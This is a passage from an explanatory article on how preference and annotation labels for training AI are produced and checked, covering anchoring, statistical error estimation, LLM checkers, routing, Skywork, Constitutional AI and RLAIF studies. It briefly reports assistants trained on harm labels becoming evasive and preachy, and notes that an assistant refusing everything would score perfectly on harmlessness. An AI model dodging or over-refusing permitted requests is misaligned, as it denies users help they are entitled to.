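Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants accepted more wrong suggestions, perhaps to avoid the extra work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Attitudes mattered more, since people who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

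Experts extracting facts may be less easily swayed by a model's draft. In *Digital Registrar*, a study of cancer pathology reports, two pathologists corrected a model's drafts and later labelled 196 of the cases again without the drafts. Agreement between the two hardly changed, which suggests that the drafts had not made their answers more alike. However, the pathologists had already worked on those cases, so the drafts may still have influenced their second set of labels.

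One way to limit anchoring is to show annotators the model's labels only after they have made their own first judgement, as was done for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about speakers' characteristics. This protects their independence but gives up most of the time saving, because they must do the whole task first.

*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) instead gives people two conflicting drafts of the same item, so that they cannot simply approve one suggestion. Jain and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing workers two sets of reasoning with opposite verdicts on a sentence. On the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, this removed the harm from its wrong verdicts. But workers gained nothing where its own verdict was right, and Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the drafts.

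## Automated checks on annotators' work

A company that pays annotators has to decide which of their labels to trust, whether they start from a draft or a blank form. It usually can't look up the right answers, because it is paying the annotators to supply them. Statistical methods for handling this problem are much older than language models.

### Gold tasks and majority votes

The simplest check is the gold task, whose answer the company already knows. Some projects use gold tasks as an entrance exam. For *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, supervisors in each subject set tasks with reference answers before the main work began. When an annotator's score differed from the reference, the supervisor read the annotator's comments to see how serious the mismatch was.

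A few gold tasks give only a rough estimate of an annotator's accuracy. If an annotator gets 16 out of 20 right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Gold tasks also work better for checking judgments about facts than judgments about tone.

Strict screening can be expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", discarded the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers but still had to pay all 41. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The same number from local students cost $68.75.

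Repeated labelling needs no known answers. Several people label the same item, and the majority label is kept. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), but the labelling costs three times as much. Majority voting also gives careless annotators as much weight as careful ones.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

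*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating each person's error rate when nobody knows the true answers. Its example was patient records, and data companies now use the method for labels.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each judge whether the same medical answers are safe. Anna agrees with Ben on 59% of the answers and with Carl on 59%, while Ben and Carl agree with each other on 52%. Assume that each of them is right more often than wrong, is equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers, and makes mistakes independently. Two annotators with accuracies p and q then agree with probability

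pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Only one set of accuracies fits all three agreement rates: 95% for Anna and 60% for each of the others.

The model then weights the votes, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) explains. In this simple case, each vote's weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 2.94 for Anna and 0.41 for Ben or Carl. If Anna marks an answer as unsafe and the other two mark it as safe, the majority label is safe. But the weighted vote favours Anna's label by about 2.1, so the answer is 89% likely to be unsafe if safe and unsafe answers are equally common.

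Real annotators may be better at spotting one label than another, so the full model estimates a separate error rate for each true label. The calculation starts from a rough guess at the labels. It uses the probable labels to estimate the annotators' error rates, uses those rates to update the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Toloka, a data-labelling company, includes the method in its Crowd-Kit software.

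As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes, the model assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. That assumption fails if annotators secretly use the same chatbot. If Ben and Carl copy every answer from one that is right 80% of the time, they always agree with each other, and each agrees with Anna 77% of the time. The same calculation then gives Ben and Carl an accuracy of 100% and Anna, who is actually the best annotator, only 77%.

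The problem can also arise when the annotators are models. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language models that classified code comments. Each model's accuracy can't be calculated from their agreement rate alone, so the researchers used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

### What language models added

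These methods compare labels but not the reasons raters give for them. In the ibuprofen example, a rater might choose B but write that B ignores a dangerous drug interaction. A vote count would still record a vote for B, but a language model could detect the contradiction and send the task back before the company accepts it.

For *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a dataset of paired news articles in four languages, three annotators compared each pair, and a majority vote settled the multiple-choice questions. The language model Command-R checked their written explanations and whether they had followed the guidelines. People reviewed a case only when all three annotators disagreed or someone appealed a rejection. Annotators appealed fewer than 10% of rejections, which the paper presents as a sign that the checks worked. This is weak evidence, because an appeal takes effort and nobody appeals when the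 model wrongly accepts a bad explanation.

Toloka runs a separate agent for each quality criterion, because one agent judging several criteria tends to give vague, averaged verdicts. Each agent receives the task, the guidelines and the submission. It can open web pages or run code, and it returns "pass", "fail" or "unable to verify".

Scale AI, one of the largest data companies, checks annotators' answers to expert-level questions by having two models solve each problem separately. If the models disagree with each other or with the annotator, they debate, and a third model decides. Scale reports that debate caught 82% of wrong answers on its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. But debate also increased the share of correct answers that were flagged as wrong, by an average of 29 percentage points across Scale's tests.

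False alarms matter more on real projects, where most answers are right. Half of the answers in Scale's tests were wrong, but its final human reviewers had been flagging only 9% of live data. If a checker caught 82% of wrong answers and wrongly flagged 30% of correct ones, then out of 100 answers, 9 of them wrong, it would flag about 7 wrong answers and 27 correct ones.

When Scale ran the debate system just before final review, the share of work that reviewers flagged fell from 9% to 1%. The true error rate may not have fallen as much, because reviewers may look less closely at work that has already passed a model's check.

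Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026) describes a broader system called Archie, in which agents check each annotation against a project's rules and people handle unusual cases. Scale requires Archie to match expert reviewers before deployment but doesn't publish Archie's error rates. Scale says AI labs accept 97% of its data at first delivery, though a customer may accept data with errors it hasn't noticed. Surge AI and Turing, two competitors, don't appear to have published comparable detail.

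Rubrics need checking too, because a vague criterion lets two graders reach different verdicts on the same response. Graders could disagree about whether a response "is suitably cautious", but it either "warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" or doesn't. Scale says its checks cover rubrics, but doesn't explain how they would detect vague criteria. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, models drafted the rubrics and experts turned them into statements that a grader could mark true or false. At least one other expert reviewed each set and sent back any criteria that failed. Senior experts also spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

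Developers can also judge annotators by how well they agree with a model's labels. *Auto-Features* (2026), which presents a dataset of car features mentioned in adverts, used a language model to relabel all 5,440 records and compared the results with the labels from 44 annotator accounts. The researchers had planned to remove only accounts that disagreed with both the model and other people, but too few records had a second human label for that rule to flag anyone. They instead removed two accounts that disagreed badly with the model, after a manual review confirmed that the annotators had misunderstood the task, and used the model's labels for those accounts' 30 records.

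### Undisclosed use of chatbots

Annotators who are supposed to work alone often use language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30% to 40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text. It also cites a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific said they used such models to answer open-ended questions. Neither figure measures use among the vetted experts AI developers now hire.

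Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 of them had noticed workers using chatbots. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, perhaps because they had run more studies or knew what to look for. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. Only five of the 44 used automated detectors. Six kept suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

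Detectors do much worse on paraphrased text, unfamiliar kinds of writing, and text that a person and a model wrote together. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that chatbot help in crowdsourced text can't yet be detected reliably. Preference labels are even harder to check, because an annotator who asks a chatbot which response is better may submit only a click. Archie includes a detector for model-written text and a check for unusual behaviour, but Scale doesn't say how often either one flags honest workers.

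*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for using AI. Instructions in an internal document barred reviewers of contractors' work from using AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", and from using AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Reviewers were to judge the overall pattern of someone's work and not reveal what had made them suspicious. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it bans language models, invests in detecting misuse, and removes experts once it confirms a case.

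Time pressure makes cheating more tempting. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a retail specialist who wrote questions meant to stump a model. As the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to three and a half, she turned off the software monitoring her computer and asked chatbots how to make her questions harder. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and, if so, had it make the text sound more human.

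Another contractor told Cox that they chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The Dawid–Skene model can handle this behavior better than it can handle several annotators using the same chatbot. It gives random choices a weight of zero and gives an annotator who is usually wrong a negative weight, so each of that annotator's votes counts as evidence for the opposite label.

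### Whether such a label counts as human

Suppose an annotator pastes the two ibuprofen answers into a chatbot and copies its choice without reading them, and a second model then approves the submission. No person has judged either answer, so the label is AI feedback, even if the dataset records it as human. If the annotator read both answers and agreed with the chatbot, the label is closer to a model's draft that a person has corrected, though nobody recorded the draft, and the buyer pays the rate for human labels in both cases.

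The usual checks may not catch annotators who use a chatbot to do their work. A capable chatbot can pass gold tasks (items with known answers), and annotators who use the same chatbot agree more often. The checking model may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot, in which case its approval is little evidence that the work is correct.

Even permitted help from a model can make it unclear how much of an answer is the annotator's own work. Scale's debate system commented on experts' answers as they worked. It suggested how to reach the solution without revealing it, and separate checks looked for text copied from models. Only 15% of contributors engaged with the suggestions, but 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one. The experts wrote the final answers, but it would be misleading to call their work unaided.

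硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on China's data industry, repeats claims that some experts put their names to synthetic data generated by models. It also says that developers have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data in disarray.

How much a label's origin matters depends on what the label is for. Velutharambath and colleagues argue that chatbot use may matter less in factual tasks than in studies of what people think. A buyer can check the answer to a sum regardless of who wrote it. But a preference label is supposed to show what a person preferred, and a chatbot's choice can't show that, even if it is sensible.

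### Audits of data that people had checked

Human checking doesn't guarantee good data either. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems, each with tests that a model's code must pass. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and removing the faulty ones. Developers also use tests of this kind to reward models in training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. According to the audit, 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one case, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name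 failed.

OpenAI had chosen the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with unfair tests are more likely to end up in such a group, so the 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole set. The audit found 82 faulty problems, 16% of the 500, and did not examine the other 362.

This way of choosing problems also tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models pass those easily. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) looked for such tests by asking four maintainers of the original software projects to review 296 AI-written code changes. It found that maintainers would not have accepted many of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

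OpenAI later compared model and human checkers on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and classed 249 as broken.

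The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the comparison can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

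## Dividing the labels between people and models

In a hybrid arrangement, a routing rule sends some items to people and leaves the rest to a model. The rule can depend on the type of task or on the model's confidence. When it depends on confidence, people label the low-confidence items from scratch instead of correcting a model's draft. Some routers have more than two options. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a production system for checking e-commerce rules that chooses between a quick model answer, a longer chain of reasoning and a human reviewer.

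### What routing can gain

Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons to label. People pick the better response 80% of the time, regardless of the comparison. The model is right on 90% of the 7,000 comparisons where it is confident and on 65% of the other 3,000.

| Who labels | Human labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Model alone | 0 | 8,250 |
| Model where confident, people elsewhere | 3,000 | 8,700 |

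Routing beats the model alone even though people are less accurate than the model overall. At Lambert's rough prices, it costs a little over $3,000, compared with $10,000 for people alone. The gain over the model alone depends only on the items that people label:

gain = items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

Here the gain is 3,000 × (0.80 − 0.65), or 450 correct labels. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, it would be right on 82.5% of both groups, and the gain would be 3,000 × (0.80 − 0.825), or −75. The developer would pay for 3,000 human labels and end up with 8,175 correct labels in total, 75 fewer than the model would have produced alone for almost no money.

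The gain also shrinks if the items that are hard for the model are also hard for people. If people label only 68% of the 3,000 correctly, routing adds just 90 correct labels.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that model graders' stated confidence is well above their accuracy. Routing can still work if higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 99%, and 65% of the time when it is 95%, a threshold of 97% separates the two groups.

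### What researchers have measured

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested confidence-based routing with their fact-checking model. On 1,918 sentences, the model was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of online workers 80.6%. The researchers then used the workers' votes only for the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little, but routing at a range of other thresholds was also more accurate than the model alone.

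The 280 human labels were votes that took about 1,500 individual judgements, because each sentence had between five and six ratings on average. When workers also saw the evidence the model had found, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that further gain. Workers from earlier rounds could take part again, and combined accuracy reached 90.3% in a later round that routed sentences to workers who did not see the evidence.

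*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain also led, found almost no gain on a wider range of tasks. It compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with online workers on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9% of 952 test questions and the workers' majority vote on 49.9%. The best rule for routing questions between them reached 69.3%, about four more questions than the model alone, which is far too small a difference for the study to detect reliably.

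Routing had little to gain, because people were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Even a perfect router would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence also did not identify those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Yet routing might have been especially useful on those tasks, because people and the model often made different mistakes. In one dataset, people caught manipulative social tactics while the model caught technical threats. The workers were not specialists, so a developer with expert raters might gain more.

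The same study also divided the work within each question between people and the model. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks on average, and people answered those where its confidence was below 0.8. In small samples of the questions the model was least sure about, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points for long documents but lowered it by 42 points for graduate-level science. It made no difference for detecting deception, where the subtasks covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

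Confidence can be just as uninformative when a model compares two items, as it does for preference labels. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models judged which of two search results was more relevant, and their average confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong choices. Sometimes a model reversed its choice when the two results swapped places, and in about 75% of those cases its confidence was above 0.95 both times. When the models chose consistently, they were right more than 85% of the time. A developer deciding which pairs to send to people might therefore do better to pick those where the model reverses its choice than to rely on the model's confidence.

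### How a developer can check the router

People normally never see the items on which the model is confident, so nobody would notice if it were often wrong about them. To check, a developer can have two people independently label a random sample of these items and of the items sent to people.

In the example with 10,000 comparisons, two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items if their mistakes are independent. The model agrees with a person on 74% of the items where it is confident and 59% of the others. Because 59% is below 68%, people are more accurate than the model on the less confident items, so routing those items to people helps. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the model would agree with a person on 69.5% of items in both groups. A few hundred items from each group are enough to detect differences this large, but not a gain of one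 or two points.

*Trust or Escalate* (2024) shows how to choose the threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer collects human labels for a calibration sample and sets a limit on how often the model may disagree with people, such as 20%. Starting with the most confident items, the developer lowers the threshold step by step and stops when they can no longer rule out a disagreement rate above the limit. For example, a threshold with 12 disagreements in 100 items passes because the true rate is very probably below 19%, but one with 15 fails because the true rate could plausibly be 22%.

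The method passes uncertain items to a stronger model, but a developer could send them to people instead. On a difficult set of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots, the method guaranteed over 80% agreement with people while judging almost 80% of the comparisons. GPT-4 almost never reached that level of agreement when it judged every comparison.

This guarantee only covers items like those in the calibration sample. A policy's responses change as it trains, so a developer would need to repeat the calibration. The procedure also relies on the grader agreeing with people more often when it is more confident. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this was not always true of GPT-4. They trained a separate estimator to rank comparisons by how likely the grader is to agree with people, which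 improved the ordering.

Agreement can also mislead when the judges share a bias. Suppose a label has an 80% chance of being right and two reviewers approve it. If each reviewer independently approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, the chance rises to 97%. But if the first judge chose a response only because it was longer, and the reviewers also favour length, their approval is little evidence that the label is right. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows for agreement to come from either a correct label or a shared bias, and can request a fresh label or a final ruling instead of another review. In simulations where shared bias made repeated reviews unreliable, this reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with estimating correctness and bias separately.

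### Learning which comparisons need a person

A developer can also train a reward model on the model's labels and look for labels that do not fit, instead of relying on the model's confidence. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this approach at Microsoft in *RLTHF* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled every pair, and a reward model was trained on those labels. Because most of the labels were right, the reward model mainly learned the patterns behind the right ones. When a label broke those patterns, the reward model scored the chosen response only slightly above the rejected one, or below it.

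The method ranks all pairs by this score difference. It automatically reverses the labels at the bottom, which are probably wrong, and sends the pairs just above them to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, and on the model labels that fit best. The method leaves out many doubtful pairs and repeats the cycle.

On Anthropic's public dataset of assistant conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% when humans labeled 6% of the data. On a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% when humans labeled 7%. Having humans label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped much less. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, policies trained on the resulting data also did slightly better than policies trained only on human labels.

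However, the "human" labels in this experiment all came from existing datasets, and the researchers had first used another reward model to find and reverse 25% of the conversation labels and 20% of the summary labels. This made the labels easier for a reward model to predict, which probably favoured a method that uses one. The results are good evidence that choosing the pairs carefully works better than choosing them at random, but weaker evidence that 6% or 7% would be enough with real raters.

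Training a router can itself require many human labels. DeSalvo, Mohri and Mohri (2025) point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* that the standard methods need every expert's answer to every training item. Their alternative asks only some of the experts about each item, and they report much lower training costs with no loss of accuracy.

### A small verified set that guides the models

People can also label a small set of examples to guide models that label the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes how the company Skywork AI used this approach to train reward models on 26 million preference pairs. The paper reports that people verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. The actual number is probably nearer 100,000, because the annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months.

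Skywork started with 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and used just under a million of them in the stage that involved people. Language models first wrote a description of each pair, which included the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good response would need. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, then used these descriptions to judge pairs. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the decision themselves.

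This is assisted rating, though Liu and colleagues call it human annotation. It also comes close to pre-labelling, because models checked many objective answers in advance and the annotators saw the verdicts.

Skywork then used the verified "gold" labels to guide a loop that ran eight times. In each round, it trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the gold pairs. For every gold pair, the system retrieved similar pairs from the unverified pool, retrieving more where the reward model had done badly. If the reward model chose the wrong response, the system retrieved eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the reward model gave to the right response. A p of 0.6 led to four new pairs and a p of 0.9 to one. Several language models labelled the new pairs and combined their votes, with up to eight similar gold pairs in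 the prompt as examples. Microsoft's method also uses the reward model's mistakes to choose what to label, but people do the labelling.

The final stage covered the other 39 million or so pairs and involved no human labeling. Skywork trained a separate reward model on gold labels alone. The system kept a pair if its original label matched this model's choice and either the choice of the best reward model from the loop or the label from the language models. This left 26 million pairs across both stages. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the system had kept and 92% of those it had reversed.

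The best reward model trained on this data had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

Skywork also measured how much the human labels contributed. In a single round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Over eight rounds, the average score reached 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it. When Skywork also added rejected pairs with their labels reversed, the gap grew to 8.5 points.

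Another test compared ways of collecting the human labels:

| What annotators had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also the model-written description | 72.1 |
| Also search engines and chatbots | 74.2 |

Unaided labels improved the score by only 0.4 points. Each method used a different set of pairs, and the choice of set could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so this gain may not be real. The full protocol's 3.2-point gain is much clearer because it is well above that variation. Skywork's results support using a small set of carefully verified labels, but not returning to unaided rating.

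Liu and colleagues also compared several labelling methods with the gold labels. Language models alone matched 75% of the gold labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without models matched 81% and 76%, and language models guided by human labels and similar gold examples matched 93% and 84%. The gold labels came from people working with models, so this test favours methods that combine the two.

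The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. The gold set is therefore less useful for questions of taste, where the language models on their own differed most from people.

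## Preference labels written by a model

Skywork's language models labelled pairs using human-verified examples as a guide. Anthropic had gone further in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which left one kind of judgement entirely to a model, guided only by written principles and a few worked examples. Lambert calls the method the earliest documented large-scale use of model-written data in this kind of training.

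### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to decline harmful requests, without collecting any human labels of harm. They began with a model that had been trained on human labels of helpfulness alone, so it usually did what it was asked. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, of which people had written 42,496 and a model the rest.

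For each prompt, the model answered, criticised its answer using a written principle, and then rewrote it. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticises that answer because doing this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and rewrites it to advise against doing so. The model went through four rounds of criticism and rewriting per prompt, each with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

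The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and large models' rewrites were about as harmless without them. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they may show some of the model's reasoning.

To produce preference labels, Anthropic next had the fine-tuned model write two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate model then received the conversation, a principle, and the two responses marked (A) and (B), and completed the phrase "The answer is:". One principle was to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic again chose at random from 16 principles, which made the resulting reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

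The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI-labelled comparisons about harm and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons about helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. Reinforcement learning then followed as usual.

In the final test, crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between their responses. They found the new assistant less harmful than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and it almost never dodged a question. But the test was not a fair comparison of human and AI labels, because it applied a different standard from the one used to collect the human labels about harm. Those labels came from an earlier project whose instructions did not penalise evasive answers, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the labels rewarded evasion. For the new test, they told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objection over an equally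 harmless one that dodged.

When a model labels data using written principles, a developer can change the standard by rewording the principles and rerunning the labelling, whereas human labels have to be collected again. Anthropic reworded its principles to discourage overreaction after too much training made the assistant preachy or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. The change seemed to help.

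### Turning two probabilities into a label

A human rater usually submits a choice, but a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can use the probabilities of the two answer tokens to produce a soft label, which records how strongly the model favors one response.

The order of the responses can distort those probabilities. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a study from Google, therefore had the model judge each pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose a model compares the two answers about ibuprofen, and must reply "1" or "2":

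| Order shown | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Share for response A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 |
| B, then A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60 |
| Average | | | 0.70 |

The two probabilities add up to only 0.75 because the model gives some probability to other tokens, so the program divides each by their sum. In this example, being shown first adds 0.10 to a response's share, and averaging the two orders cancels the effect. If a model gave 0.90 to whichever response came first, averaging would produce a label of 0.50, which indicates no preference between the responses.

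Lee and colleagues measured position bias in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. When the two responses were swapped, the largest model still chose the same position for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the response shown first, while the two smaller ones nearly always chose the one shown second. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every model, and labeling each pair in both orders takes twice as many model calls.

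The reward model then learns from the soft label. If it gives A a probability p of winning, its loss is

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The loss is smallest when p is 0.7, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A hard label that names A would keep pushing the scores further apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones.

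Soft labels work less well when the model reasons before it answers. The reasoning usually ends by stating which response is better, so the probability of the matching token is close to 1 even in doubtful cases. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without that limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. The problem has become more common because developers now usually have the model explain its reasoning before it chooses, according to Lambert.

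The label also depends on whether the model scores each response separately or chooses between them. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared the two methods using Llama 3.1 405B on pairs that people had already labelled. For harmlessness, the response with the higher score matched the human choice in 82% of pairs, compared with 60% when the model chose directly. The gap was about 6 points for helpfulness and for summaries. The figures for direct choices average the accuracy from the two orders in which the responses can be shown, so position bias lowers them in a way that it wouldn't if the model's probabilities had been averaged across both orders first.

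### Character training

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a variant of Constitutional AI meant to instil broad traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The company first used this variant for Claude 3.

Researchers wrote a list of traits, including telling people the truth even when they might not want to hear it. Claude then wrote messages a user might send that were relevant to a trait. It had the traits in view as it wrote several responses to each message and ranked them by how well they fit its intended character. For example, if a user asked whether a clumsy poem was ready to publish, a kind but honest response should rank above flattery. Anthropic trained a preference model, its name for a reward model, on these rankings.

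In this setup, Claude writes the prompts, the responses and the labels. People choose and word the traits, and Anthropic's researchers closely checked how each one changed Claude's behaviour. Those checks are important because if Claude misunderstands a trait, it will probably write responses that reflect the misunderstanding and then rank them highly.

Anthropic's account gives no measurements of how closely Claude's rankings match the ones people would give, and *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* notes that the exact pipeline isn't public. *Character training side effects* describes Open Character Training, an open version with no ranking step. A strong model writes a response with the list of traits in view, the model being trained writes one without it, and the strong model's response always counts as the better one.

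### Trials against human labels

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels more directly. They had the largest PaLM 2 model label public datasets of paired responses that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy from the same starting model. Three people ranked each set of resulting responses.

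The table shows how often raters preferred the first policy in each comparison. Both kinds of training made responses longer, and raters may favour longer responses, so the table also gives estimated rates for responses of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
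| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Raters had no clear preference between the policies trained on human and AI labels. To judge harmlessness, they instead marked each response as harmful or harmless. They marked 88% of responses as harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. This test didn't measure whether the responses were still useful, so an assistant that refused every request would score 100%.

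Mixing human and model labels brought no benefit for summaries. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label for a pair of summaries cost $0.67, about 11 times as much as an AI label at $0.06. The AI figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers labelling the pair twice, once with the summaries in each order, with about 830 tokens of input and 61 of reasoning each time. The human figure is based on Google Cloud's rate per word. Neither includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the labelling system. At Lambert's 2026 prices, a human label costs more than 100 times as much as an AI label.

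### Where the improvement came from

Training on AI labels can improve a policy even when labeling is not the best use of the model that wrote them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) examined a recipe that was common among open models. Developers first fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4.

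The labels helped, in some cases raising a model's win rate against a fixed baseline by more than 10 percentage points. But when Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4's own answers to the same prompts, without the labels, the models did as well as those trained with the labels, or better. Training them further on GPT-4's preference labels brought little or no gain. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from making up for weak answers in the fine-tuning data.

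The model that supplied the labels also judged the results, using the same instructions. This should have favoured the policies trained on its labels, which makes their failure to win more convincing.

A simulation by Sharma and colleagues suggests why imitating a strong model can work better than preference training. In a problem with 100 possible answers, a weak model's answers ranked around the 40th percentile and a strong model's around the 80th. Preference training improved the weak model, but only within the range of answers it already tended to give. Copying the strong model led to better answers on average.

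These experiments did not include human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human labels. People can often recognize better answers than they can write, so training a policy on their comparisons can improve it more than training it on their written answers. For a model, comparing two long answers can take more compute than writing one, because it has to process both.

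This criticism doesn't affect Lee and colleagues' finding that AI labels worked about as well as human labels, because both policies began from the same model. The improvement over that starting model is weaker evidence for AI feedback, because the labels came from a much larger model. Lee and colleagues describe training on such labels as a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, and they did not test whether imitating the larger model's answers would have worked as well. But in one experiment on helpful dialogue, the starting policy and the model that scored its responses were identical. Raters still preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, a gain that a stronger teacher can't explain.

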